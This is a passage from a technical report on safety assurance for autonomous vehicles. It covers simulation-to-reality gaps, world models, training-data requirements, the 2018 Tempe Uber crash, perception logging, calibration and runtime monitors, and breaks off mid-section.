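*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) recommends that the assurance case justify confidence in both the modelled behaviour and the software that runs the simulation. It also recommends that engineers make tests as repeatable as possible and justify any change the system needs to run in the simulator. The track study had both problems. Five simulations with identical settings produced different paths, and Apollo would not start from the real car's starting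 position, so the researchers had to move that position slightly.

If engineers have measured how far the simulator is from reality, they can include the difference in their tests. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) adds the measured error to the simulator as uncertainty and then tests the controller on random runs. By the rule of three, 300 runs without a failure give 95% confidence that at least 99% of runs are safe. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the error for each system state and command. These methods suit errors in how the simulator models a machine's movement, but they don't account for objects missing from the simulator, such as pedestrians or lorries.

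Engineers can also use simulation to get more information out of a small number of real tests. In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), mostly researchers at the chip company NVIDIA, run *n* tests both in reality and in simulation, and *k* further tests only in simulation. *F* is the real result, *G* the simulated result in the same test, and *G*′ the result of a further simulation. They estimate the real average as

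(1/*n*) Σ (*F*ᵢ − *βG*ᵢ) + (1/*k*) Σ *βG*′ⱼ,

where *β* determines how much the simulations count. Suppose that in 100 paired tests the car keeps an average of 5.0 metres from pedestrians in reality and 6.2 metres in simulation, and that the average over 10,000 further simulations is 6.0 metres. With *β* = 1, the estimate is 5.0 − 6.2 + 6.0 = 4.8 metres. The simulator overstates the distance, but the paired tests correct for this.

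With the best choice of *β*, the variance of the estimate is

(1/*n*) (1 − *ρ*²*k*/(*k* + *n*)) Var(*F*),

where *ρ* is the correlation between the real and simulated results. At a correlation of 0.9, the 100 paired tests and 10,000 simulations are as informative as about 500 real tests. At 0.5 they are worth only 133. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) applies a similar method to robots.

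This is probably the best use of an imperfect simulator when engineers want an average. It helps much less with rare failures, because if the car never fails in the 100 real tests, engineers can't tell from them whether simulated failures correlate with real ones. Luo and colleagues describe the method as only one part of validation and leave extreme results and known weaknesses to other tests.

### Learned world models as simulators

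In an ordinary simulator, engineers write the rules for roads, vehicles and sensors. A *learned world model* is a neural network that has been trained on recordings to predict what the cameras will show next, given what the car does. Developers can connect a driving system to it, so that the system reacts to the generated images and the model generates new ones in response. (The causal models that York proposes for hazard analysis are a different kind of world model.)

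The appeal of world models is their realistic sensor data, which the simulator in the model-car experiment lacked. Companies already use them. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes a model that generates 45 seconds of driving from seven camera views, which Xiaomi uses to test its own driving software. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) tests a driving system in a world model and includes two checks that the simulation itself does not cause failures. In those tests, other road users follow their recorded paths, so a cyclist would not swerve if the car braked late.

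*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) explains why the usual approval procedures do not fit these models. Engineers can check the physics of an ordinary simulator against measurements, or a reconstructed street against the recording it came from, but a fully generative model produces futures for which no recording exists. It has also learned mostly from human drivers, who seldom steer towards a pedestrian or brake two seconds too late, so its predictions are least reliable for the mistakes that a safety test should examine.

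The study tested two such models, Vista and Epona, on 400 clips of real driving. It commanded each model to carry out a manoeuvre and used a separate network to infer the car's path from the generated video.

| Measure | Vista (2024) | Epona (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from real video (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Generated car carried out the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Generated car ended within 3 metres of the commanded point | 8% | 28% |
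| Longest period with an average position error of at most 1.8 metres | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista produced slightly more realistic video but followed commands much worse. Both did better than chance, which is one manoeuvre in eight. But the car in the earlier braking example takes about 2.5 seconds to react and stop from 30 mph on a dry road, and 3.9 seconds on a slippery one. Vista would lose track of the car's position before it stopped on either road, and Epona would do so before it stopped on the slippery one. Newer models may keep track for longer, but a clip that still looks right after 45 seconds does not show that the car went where it should have.

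Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence. At the first level, a model only has to generate plausible video, and at the second it has to respond to commands. At the third, its developers must state the conditions and the period for which its responses are valid, and the model must be built not to run outside them. At the fourth, the developers must be able to tell the simulator's failures from the car's. The model's results count as evidence of safety only at the fifth level, when the developers have measured the agreement between simulated and real outcomes. Nobody has yet established that these levels are complete or in the right order, but the requirement at the fifth level is hard to dispute.

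Robotics researchers have gone furthest in measuring that agreement, because a robot arm can repeat a task many times without endangering anyone. They have consistently found that the generated video may show a gripper picking up an object that the real gripper missed. *ProWorld* (2026) reports that such errors can inflate success rates and hide real failures. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) found that its comparison models often overestimated success, and that optimism about failures involving contact remained a problem. For a car, the equivalent might be a generated video in which it passes a cyclist it would actually have hit.

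Training on failures makes predictions of success more accurate. Adding failed attempts to ProWorld's training data reduced false successes. *DreamTrue* (2026) reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, although it compared those rates with results from an ordinary simulator, not from real robots.

Some results look much better. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared six robot control systems over 90 matched sessions each and found a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates. *PlayWorld* (2026) found a correlation of 0.88, using 20 real trials for each control system. A high correlation means that the model ranks the systems well, but its predictions can still be consistently far too high or too low. If three systems succeed 10%, 20% and 30% of the time and the model predicts 40%, 50% and 60%, the correlation is a perfect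 1. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* also gave the world model the robot's whole sequence of actions, so the test did not show how a control system would react to errors in the generated images.

Agreement for six systems does not guarantee agreement for a seventh either. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a new system may reach states the model was not trained on, or exploit a flaw in the model. Developers who improve a car by testing it repeatedly in the same world model run this risk, because they tend to keep the changes that score well there. Learned models are already a good source of scenarios to investigate, but evidence that a car is safe should come from tests in which somebody has compared the models with reality.

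### What a dataset has to contain

For a component that learns from examples, a dataset replaces the written specification. Nobody writes down what a stop sign looks like from every angle in every kind of weather. If the dataset has no images of half-hidden stop signs, the developers have in effect left those signs out of the detector's specification.

York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) takes developers through six stages: the component's role in the system, its safety requirements, the data, the training, the verification and the deployment. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a stop-sign detector. One safety requirement is that the detector correctly finds any stop sign within 80 metres on the car's path in 95% of video frames. The data then need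 four properties.

| Property | Requirement in the example | What the developers find and do |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | All signs are ones found on UK roads | The images come from Germany, so they remove irrelevant signs |
| Completeness | The images cover every viable combination of rain, fog, glare, light, obscuration and damage | There is too little heavy rain, so they add synthetic images |
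| Accuracy | The box around a sign contains all of it, even the hidden parts | They train the people who label images and check a random sample |
| Balance | Every sign in the Highway Code appears equally often | They remove some speed limit signs and merge rare wildlife warnings into one class |

The example shows how a dataset can meet its written requirements and still misrepresent the town. Removing the German signs leaves the remaining ones on the right-hand side of the road, but British drivers expect them on the left. Complete coverage would also take a lot of data, because the ranges in the example allow 1,728 combinations even without varying the sign's position or background. The synthetic rain has the same problem as the simulator, since a detector may work in artificial rain and fail in real rain. The word "heavy" also needs care because, as Zou warns, simulators, perception models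 and runtime monitors may each use a different interpretation of the operating limits.

A detector that meets the 95% requirement could miss scattered frames of every sign, in which case the car would still stop, or it could miss every frame of one sign in twenty, in which case the car would drive past that sign. Paterson and colleagues explain that the car gets many chances to see each sign, but successive frames are nearly identical and the detector's errors on them are not independent. Testers should therefore count missed signs as well as missed frames. They should also keep all the frames of a drive in the same dataset, because otherwise the detector may be tested on images nearly identical to ones it saw in training.

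*Label errors* are mistakes in the labels that a dataset treats as correct. Suppose that the people labelling 10,000 stop signs overlook 100 of them, mostly behind leaves. In training, the detector learns from these images to treat half-hidden signs as background. In testing, it is marked correct when it misses one of these signs and given a false alarm when it finds one. Engineers can adjust a score for label errors if they know how common the errors are, but these errors are concentrated in the cases where the detector probably needs the most improvement. Random checks may not reveal them if the checkers have the same habits as the labellers.

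AMLAS requires three separate datasets. Developers use one to train and tune the detector and another to compare candidate detectors. The third is for verification, and developers do not use it while building the detector. Otherwise, they could keep adjusting the detector until it passed verification.

The verification data do not have to be balanced or complete. Paterson and colleagues expect them to over-represent realistic cases that are likely to cause trouble, such as fog combined with a partly hidden sign in poor light, because a random sample may contain too few of these cases to estimate the miss rate precisely. Suppose the detector misses 1% of signs in clear weather and 20% in fog, and fog is present 2% of the time. A random sample of 1,000 signs would include about 20 in fog, of which the detector might miss four. The 95% interval for the miss rate in fog would be 6% to 44%. With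 500 signs in fog and 100 misses, the interval would narrow to between 17% and 24%.

The overall score on such a test is not the miss rate on the road. With half the signs in fog, the detector would miss 10.5% of them. To get the rate for the town, engineers have to weight the results by the real weather, as in importance sampling:

0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 20% = 1.4%.

If the company moves the car to a coastal town with fog 15% of the time, the rate rises to 3.9%, although the detector is the same. This is *distribution shift*, a difference between the mix of situations in testing and the mix in use. Engineers who know how often the town has fog can recalculate the rate without collecting more images. But if the 20% itself changes, for instance because sea fog is thicker or a new camera handles it worse, they need new data from the coast.

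ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI safety in road vehicles that the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024, defines a separate life cycle for datasets. Developers have to set requirements for a dataset, design and collect it, check it, analyse how its shortcomings could affect safety, and maintain it. Like AMLAS, it makes the data part of the safety argument. Maintenance is useful because road layouts, vehicles and cameras change after the images are collected. Neither document can specify how many images of fog are enough, since that depends on the town, the detector and what the rest of the car does when the detector misses a sign.

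## What sensors and predictions record at runtime

A car in service collects its own evidence about the town. Its log might contain an entry for a pedestrian 50 metres ahead, crossing from left to right at 1.4 metres per second. Only the distance comes more or less directly from a sensor. Software works out the rest, and each step leaves something out or adds an assumption.

### From reflected light to a log entry

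Suppose a laser pulse from the car's lidar hits the woman with the pushchair. The echo returns after 334 nanoseconds, the time light takes to travel 50 metres and back. If the beams are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees vertically, about 14 hit an adult at 50 metres but only three or four at 100 metres, and the software has to work out everything else from those points.

| Step | What the car now has | What drops out | What the software adds |
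|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor reading | Distances and brightnesses | Anything between the beams or behind a parked van | Nothing yet, though the sensor adds noise |
| Detection | A box around a group of points | Groups too small or faint to pass a threshold | A decision that the points belong to one object |
| Class label | "Pedestrian" | The pushchair, her age, the phone in her hand | Assumptions about how pedestrians behave |
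| Track | Her positions over time | Detections that the software links to another object | A speed and direction |
| Predicted path | One or more likely routes | Routes the designers did not consider | A goal, such as reaching the far kerb |
| Log entry | Selected values with a time | Whatever the developers chose not to store | A common format for measurements and guesses |

The objects, tracks and predicted paths that the car holds at any moment make up its world model, or running model, of the street. The car builds this model while it drives. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* that for a simple control system, by contrast, engineers use equations about the world during design, and the finished system contains them only indirectly, as rules for control.

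Rushby (2022), in *Models, Perception, Validation*, uses the computer scientist Edward Lee's distinction between scientific models, which describe how the world is, and engineering models, which prescribe how something should be. A car's specification is an engineering model, so a car that does not match it is wrong. The running model describes the street, so a mismatch there is an error in the model. But the designers chose the labels and goals that the running model uses, so their mistakes can appear in the log as if they were observations.

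### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with an experimental Uber driving system killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. There was no pedestrian crossing, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The final report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes how the system classified her and predicted her path as the car approached at about 44 mph.

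| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
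| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The system detected her from about 107 metres away and kept detecting her until the crash. But it treated her as standing still or moving along the road, when she was walking across it. She had just entered the left lane 3.9 seconds before impact and was partly in the car's lane 2.4 seconds later. If the lane was about 3.6 metres wide, she was moving at roughly 1.5 metres per second, an ordinary walking pace. Her successive positions were probably enough to predict where she was going.

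The software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever the label changed, so it did not use them. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would follow the lane, and it treated "other" objects as stationary. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crossing. It could still have predicted her path from her speed if it had consistently labelled her a pedestrian, but it never labelled her as one.

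At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around the woman to the right. At 1.2 seconds, it could no longer do so and recognised an emergency. Uber's engineers were worried about false alarms, so they had programmed the car to delay braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The car did not alert the operator when this delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer prevent it, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator steered 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

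Removing the one-second delay alone would have changed little, although it looks like the worst of these choices. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s² per second. Reaching the maximum of 7 m/s² took 1.4 seconds, longer than the time left. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, a car that started braking at once under that limit would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. The four seconds of wrong predictions had already used up most of the time available to brake.

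The Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the crash. Uber had switched it off because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no rule for conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by a video she was streaming on her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. People at Uber knew that pedestrians crossed the road away from designated crossings. The fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators reported meeting such pedestrians occasionally, and operator training covered the situation. The part of the software that assigned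 goals did not use this knowledge.

### What the Tempe log could reveal

The log was good evidence of what the system had calculated and when. Investigators compared its record of the car's movements with data from Volvo's separate recorders, and the two agreed. They also checked the operator's statement that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction.

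Investigators knew that the label "vehicle" was wrong because they knew who had died, but the log could not show the error. The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so a search for faults alone would have found nothing. A slight communication delay also makes it unclear whether the planned slowdown began before the operator touched the wheel.

The video also misleadingly suggested that a human had almost no time to react. In the forward camera's recording, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who went to the site at the same time of night could see much further than the video suggested. They concluded that an attentive operator could have seen her 3.9 seconds before impact and stopped in time by braking fully within the next 1.9 seconds.

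Uber later ran the crash's sensor data through newer software. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a background document for the investigation, Uber said this version labelled the woman a pedestrian at 88 metres and would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is evidence that the engineers fixed this failure, but it is weak evidence about other failures, because the engineers already knew which case the software had to pass. The replay also becomes less realistic once the simulated car brakes, because the data were recorded from a car that did not brake.

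### Accurate models and safe actions

Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2020), in *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems*, propose splitting assurance into whether the car's running model is accurate and whether its actions are safe given that model. The car in Tempe failed on both. Until 1.2 seconds before impact, its running model was wrong about where the woman was going. After that, the model correctly placed her in the car's way, but the car still did not brake hard.

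The second question is easier to answer. Even if a neural network plans the car's route, engineers can write conventional software that checks the plan against the model and rejects it if, for example, it passes through a pedestrian. They can assure this checker with established methods. But the checker also needs a model. If it builds one with simple conventional software, that model will probably be cruder than the car's own and cause false alarms. If it uses machine learning, engineers have to assure the machine learning too. Jha and colleagues therefore focus assurance mainly on the model's accuracy.

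The model does not have to match the street exactly, but any plan that is safe in the model *M* must also be safe in the world *W*. The reverse need not hold. A model that places a pedestrian two metres closer than she is may make the car stop early, which is acceptable, but one that places her two metres further away may make it stop too late.

To keep the model accurate, they would reverse the usual order of perception. Most systems work from sensor readings up to objects, and a single reading can overturn what the system has learned about an object over several seconds. Under *predictive processing*, the car uses its model to predict the next reading and then corrects the model by an amount that depends on the error. Engineers have long done this for simple quantities with the *Kalman filter*:

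new estimate = prediction + *K* × (reading − prediction), where *K* = *σ*ₚ² / (*σ*ₚ² + *σ*ᵣ²).

Here *σ*ₚ and *σ*ᵣ are the typical errors of the prediction and the reading. Suppose the model predicts that a pedestrian is 30 metres away, with a typical error of 0.5 metres, and a sensor with a typical error of 1 metre gives a reading of 31 metres. Then *K* is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, and the new estimate is 30.2 metres. A reading of 40 metres would differ from the prediction by about nine times the expected amount. The car's software should then check for a cause, such as a sensor fault or a second person, before it changes the estimate by two metres.

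Jha and colleagues want to extend this to labels and intentions. A car could keep two versions of an uncertain object, one as a bicycle and one as a pedestrian. Bicycles usually move with the traffic and pedestrians across it, so the two versions predict different positions, and the next few readings would fit one better than the other. In Tempe, the pedestrian version would probably have fit better, even though the lidar's final label, bicycle, was partly right.

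The paper's authors point out that it contains no mathematics or case study, so they argue for a design without testing it. They also identify the design's main weakness. A car that cannot detect red cars builds a model without them, predicts that it will see none, and sees none, so its prediction errors stay small until it hits one. They propose to look for such faults in simulation, where testers can compare the car's model with the simulated world. That works only if simulated red cars cause the same failure as real ones. Four years later, Bloomfield and Rushby still described assured perception as a longer-term challenge and held that nobody can guarantee the accuracy of a model built by a learned perception system.

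### Why the data and the street disagree

Every sensor has physical limits. The Uber car's radars could scan 180 metres ahead across 20 degrees, but only 65 metres across 90 degrees. Tesla's Full Self-Driving, an assistance system that a driver must supervise, relies on cameras alone. This makes poor visibility harder to recognise, because the only evidence comes from the cameras it affects. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, investigated nine crashes in conditions such as glare and airborne dust, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) found that, in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not recognise the poor visibility, or did not warn the driver, until immediately before impact.

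Detection algorithms must balance missed objects against false ones. Suppose a detector reports a non-existent object in 1% of frames. Requiring a detection in three consecutive frames would cut that to one in a million if errors in successive frames were independent, but they are not. At ten frames per second, it would also delay every true detection by 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 44 mph travels about four metres. Uber's one-second delay before braking came from the same trade-off, and the car travelled about 19 metres in that time. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and reported no increase in false alarms at speeds up to 25 mph.

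Hardware can fail obviously, as when the Watchkeeper drone recorded impossible engine speeds, or drift without warning. A sensor misaligned by one degree places an object 100 metres away 1.7 metres to one side, which could be the difference between the pavement and the road. Because computers need time to process each frame and have limited storage, engineers may reduce the resolution, skip frames or store only a summary. Investigators then cannot recover the missing detail.

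People are part of the recording system too. Uber's test cars used to carry two operators, one to watch the road and one to note unusual events on a laptop. In late 2017 Uber gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. A tablet made the notes quicker to enter, but the driver would still have the least time for them in the most difficult traffic. The operator of the Tempe car looked down towards where she had put her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, and she could not have reported anything she missed while doing so.

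Other errors come from the designers' models. In the Tempe case, the model did not include crossing the road as a goal, so the data recorded a series of stationary objects. Such an entry does not show whether the object was measured as stationary or the software assumed it was for lack of a better prediction.

### Objects that leave no record

The Tempe crash was comparatively easy to investigate because the system had detected something. A complete miss would have left no label or path to examine.

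A detector's log has no entries for the objects it missed, so nobody can calculate its miss rate from that log. If 1,000 people cross a road and the detector finds 990, the log contains 990 people and no misses. If it finds only 900, the log still contains no misses, and it looks as if fewer people had crossed.

Crashes reveal some objects the system missed, but crashes can also be missing from the data. NHTSA's review of Tesla's material found further crashes in similar conditions, and in each the system had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla also described limitations in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting. In July 2026, with the investigation still open, NHTSA asked Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) which visibility conditions the system cannot recognise.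 Answering this requires another source of information about the weather, because records of the conditions the system did recognise don't include the ones it missed.

Jha and colleagues suggest that a car can allow for some of what it misses by adding "ghosts" to its model, such as a possible vehicle behind a lorry that blocks the view. The car then drives as if something might be there until it can see. This helps when the car knows that its view is blocked, but not when the detector fails to recognise a pedestrian in plain sight. They argue that ghosts only make the model more cautious and so cannot make it less safe. However, too many ghosts could leave the car with no safe option, and braking suddenly for one might cause a rear-end collision.

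### Second sensors, later frames and human reviewers

A second sensor can record what the first one misses, and the overlap between their records can be used to estimate how many pedestrians both missed. If the camera detects *n*₁ pedestrians, the lidar detects *n*₂ and *m* appear in both records, the estimated total number of pedestrians is *n*₁*n*₂/*m*, provided the two sensors miss people independently.

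Suppose 10,000 pedestrians cross, and heavy spray hides 100 of them from both sensors. Of the other 9,900, the camera detects 99% and the lidar 98%.

| | Pedestrians |
|---|---|
| Found by the camera | 9,801 |
| Found by the lidar | 9,702 |
| Found by both | 9,605 |
| Estimated total (9,801 × 9,702 / 9,605) | 9,900 |
| Missed by both, according to the estimate | 2 |
| Actually missed by both | 102 |

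The method detects the ordinary misses almost perfectly but fails to detect anyone in the spray. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that diverse systems are generally more reliable, but they add that it is difficult to show that diversity helps in a particular case, and by how much.

A second sensor also helps only if the software uses it well. The Uber car had radar, lidar and cameras, but its software prioritised some sensors over others and favoured recent observations, so an object's label could change as one source replaced another. Jha and colleagues call the result a "flickering" identification. While the car was driving, these disagreements erased the woman's track, although an engineer could have learned a lot from them afterwards.

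After a drive, engineers can use later frames instead of another sensor to correct earlier labels. The car collects more points and a sharper image as it gets closer to an object, so engineers can change a distant "other" to a pedestrian in every frame back to the first detection. They can then measure how far away the car should have recognised the pedestrian. This method needs at least one good detection. If the same network supplies the later labels, it may repeat the mistake at close range, and a person who leaves the camera's view after two blurred frames never gets a better label.

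Human reviewers can find people whom the software missed, as long as the video shows them. Uber regularly reviewed segments of its recordings, but in the Tempe video the woman became visible more than three seconds after the radar detected her. If reviewers choose segments in which the software reported something odd, they will rarely find objects that it missed without reporting anything odd. Choosing segments at random avoids that bias, but reviewers then have to watch many hours to find a rare miss. If a serious miss happens once in 1,000 hours of driving, 100 randomly chosen hours have about a 10% chance of including one.

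### Checking predicted probabilities

A better running model would include its uncertainty. For example, the car might record a 50% chance of a bicycle, a 40% chance of a pedestrian and a 10% chance of something else, instead of just "bicycle". Such probabilities are *calibrated* if events to which the car gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Engineers need many predictions, not just one, to check calibration.

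Suppose a car predicts whether each of 1,000 people at the kerb will step into the road.

| Predicted chance | People | Expected to step out | Stepped out | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 800 | 16 | 40 | 5% |
| 30% | 150 | 45 | 42 | 28% |
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 40 | 80% |

A common summary is the *expected calibration error*, the average difference between the predicted and actual rates, weighted by the number of people in each row:

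0.8 × 3 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.05 × 10 = 3.2 percentage points.

The first row is more dangerous than the last, although the last looks worse. The car will already be slowing down for people with a predicted 90% chance of stepping out, so a true rate of 80% hardly matters. But if the car slows whenever the chance is at least 4%, it should slow for the 800 people in the first row and does not, so 40 of them step out in front of it while it is still at full speed.

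Engineers can correct this by replacing 2% with 5%. The correction holds for a similar mix of streets and people, but may fail beside a tram stop where people run for the tram. Good calibration alone is also not enough. A car that gave everyone the average chance of 12.2% would be perfectly calibrated on these data, but it could not tell a person waiting for a bus from one about to cross.

The table also includes only people the car detected. If the car missed another 20 people at the kerb and ten of them stepped out, the table would be the same.

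## Runtime monitors: detecting when the model no longer fits

A car can check whether it is in conditions where its designers expected it to detect pedestrians, even though it has no direct way to find out that it has failed to detect one. A *runtime monitor* makes such checks during operation by comparing the system's inputs, outputs or surroundings with stated limits. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) explain in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 publications, that engineers often use changes in the data as a stand-in for errors they cannot observe.

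### From an assumption to a check

Engineers take an assumption from the safety analysis and find a measurement that indicates whether it holds. They then set a threshold and decide what the system should do when the measurement crosses it. For a car that has to stop within 25 metres at a crossing, the monitors might look like this.

| Assumption | Measurement | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
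| The road is dry | Rain sensor | Any rain | Slow from 30 to 25 mph |
| The road is free of ice | Air temperature | Below 3 °C after rain | Pull over and stop |
| The sensors report people from at least 25 metres | Distance at which the lidar detects lamp posts that are on the map | Under 40 metres | Slow down |
| The car is on a street its designers have mapped | Satellite position | 200 metres from the edge of the map | Hand over to a human driver |

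A monitor rarely measures the assumption itself. For example, a shaded bridge can be icy when the air is at 4 °C, so the car could drive onto ice even though the second monitor was working as designed.

The threshold has to leave time for the response. If a human driver needs ten seconds to take over, a car at 30 mph travels 134 metres in that time, so an alarm at the edge of the map would come too late. Measurements also fluctuate. If visibility hovers around a single threshold of 40 metres, the car will keep slowing down and speeding up, so engineers may require visibility to exceed 60 metres before the car speeds up again.

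Stopping is not always safe either, for instance in the fast lane of a motorway. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* cites research in which the timing and manner of stopping after a fault affected safety. A *minimal risk manoeuvre* is a planned way of reaching a reasonably safe state, such as a stop on the hard shoulder. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes a car that has left its operational design domain (ODD) without detecting it. The car might still drive normally but be unable to carry out this manoeuvre, so whether it stopped safely after a failure would depend on luck.

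### Monitoring the operating limits

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) derives a runtime check for a self-parking car from the hazard that the car fails to detect an obstacle. The paper uses a fault tree to trace this hazard to conditions such as rain, fog, poor light and speed, then gives each condition measurable limits. For example, heavy rain starts at 0.77 cm per hour, and the thickest grade of fog means visibility below 60 metres. During operation, a network of linked probabilities uses the measurements to produce a confidence score instead of a yes or no. Experts supply the initial probabilities.

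They also use an algorithm to refine the limits from simulated drives, and some of the rules it produces are strange. If the rules use the same units as the paper's table of limits, one of them counts a fast car in very heavy rain as inside its ODD when visibility is 2,615 metres or less, but outside it when visibility is better. The rule probably reflects which simulations happened to go badly. Engineers should read such rules before letting a monitor enforce them.

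A monitor can enforce only the limits it has data for. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested monitors for a neural network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. The ODD required clear daylight and no fog or rain. But the dataset had no weather information, so the ODD monitor checked only the aircraft's position and angles.

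*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) divides the safety argument for such a monitor into separate claims, using automated trucks as its example. The truck has to classify the conditions correctly, recognise from them that it has left its ODD, and carry out the minimal risk manoeuvre. If it mistakes heavy snow for light snow, it neither recognises that it has left its ODD nor carries out the manoeuvre.

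Checks of this kind have also been tested in flight, and the results in *Ensuring Safety of Machine Learning Components Using Operational Design Domain* (2023) indicated that monitoring the ODD can support both performance and safety. An alarm may still come late if it depends only on the current measurement. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* instead trains a monitor to predict from a series of observations whether the system is about to leave its ODD.

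### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An input can be inside the ODD and still be unlike anything in the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a review by York researchers, illustrates this with a traffic sign detector for European roads. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's ODD. A rare European sign is inside it but may appear in very few training images. The detector may also fail on a sign that was in the training data, because it did not learn that sign during training.

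An *out-of-distribution detector* checks for inputs unlike the training data, such as the rare sign. It would not flag the third sign, which resembles the training data. To find errors on inputs like this, Dario and colleagues use what they call an *out-of-model-scope* monitor, which examines the network's internal signals or outputs.

Their simple out-of-distribution detector adapts a method from *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025).

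1. Before release, calculate four properties of every training image: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (how varied the pixels are) and the amount of edges.
2. Fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities with a minimum and a maximum, to the values of each property.
3. Use each curve to set a lower and an upper limit that exclude the most extreme values, for example 1% at each end.
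4. In operation, calculate the same four properties for each new image.
5. Flag the image if any property is outside its limits.

Each of the four checks excludes 1% at each end, so together they flag up to 8% of ordinary images. They can also miss unusual content. For example, a child in an unfamiliar costume hardly changes a picture's brightness.

Dario and colleagues tested the monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The runway detector was wrong on 20% of the images under a strict standard for how closely its outline had to match the runway. The percentages below are calculated from their results.

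| Monitor | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected | Share of rejected outputs that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD (position and angles) | 23% | 20% | 22% |
| Out-of-distribution (image properties) | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Out-of-model-scope (internal signals) | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 24% |

Rejecting images at random would give 20% in the last column, so the first two monitors were barely better than chance at finding errors. This is a harsh test of the ODD monitor, which is meant to keep the system within the conditions it was designed for rather than to find errors. Even so, the three monitors together rejected 41% of all images and let through half of the errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors that reject so many usable images are not yet suitable for safety-critical systems.

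Results from road traffic are no better. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) monitored the internal signals of a lidar detector on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. The monitor had to flag frames in which the detector missed at least one road user in a corridor 11 metres wide and 50 metres long in front of the car. The detector made such misses in 15% of the 6,019 test frames.

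| Frames with a miss that the best monitor flagged | Other frames it flagged |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

Random guessing would give the same percentage in both columns. Using the detector's own confidence was worse than guessing, probably because frames with a miss tend to contain more objects, and the detector is likely to be confident about at least one of them. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend their monitor as additional evidence that takes little computation to produce, not as a safety mechanism on its own.

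The best detector can depend on how engineers score it. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, compares detectors on nine kinds of anomaly. For one kind, the detector with the fewest false alarms at 95% detection was not the one that ranked anomalies best overall. Some detectors also raise the alarm sooner than others, and in a car that may matter more than a slightly better score.

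### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector for 27 datasets and two image classifiers to see what it would achieve. They knew which test images came from outside the training distribution, so the simulated monitor could reject exactly those images.

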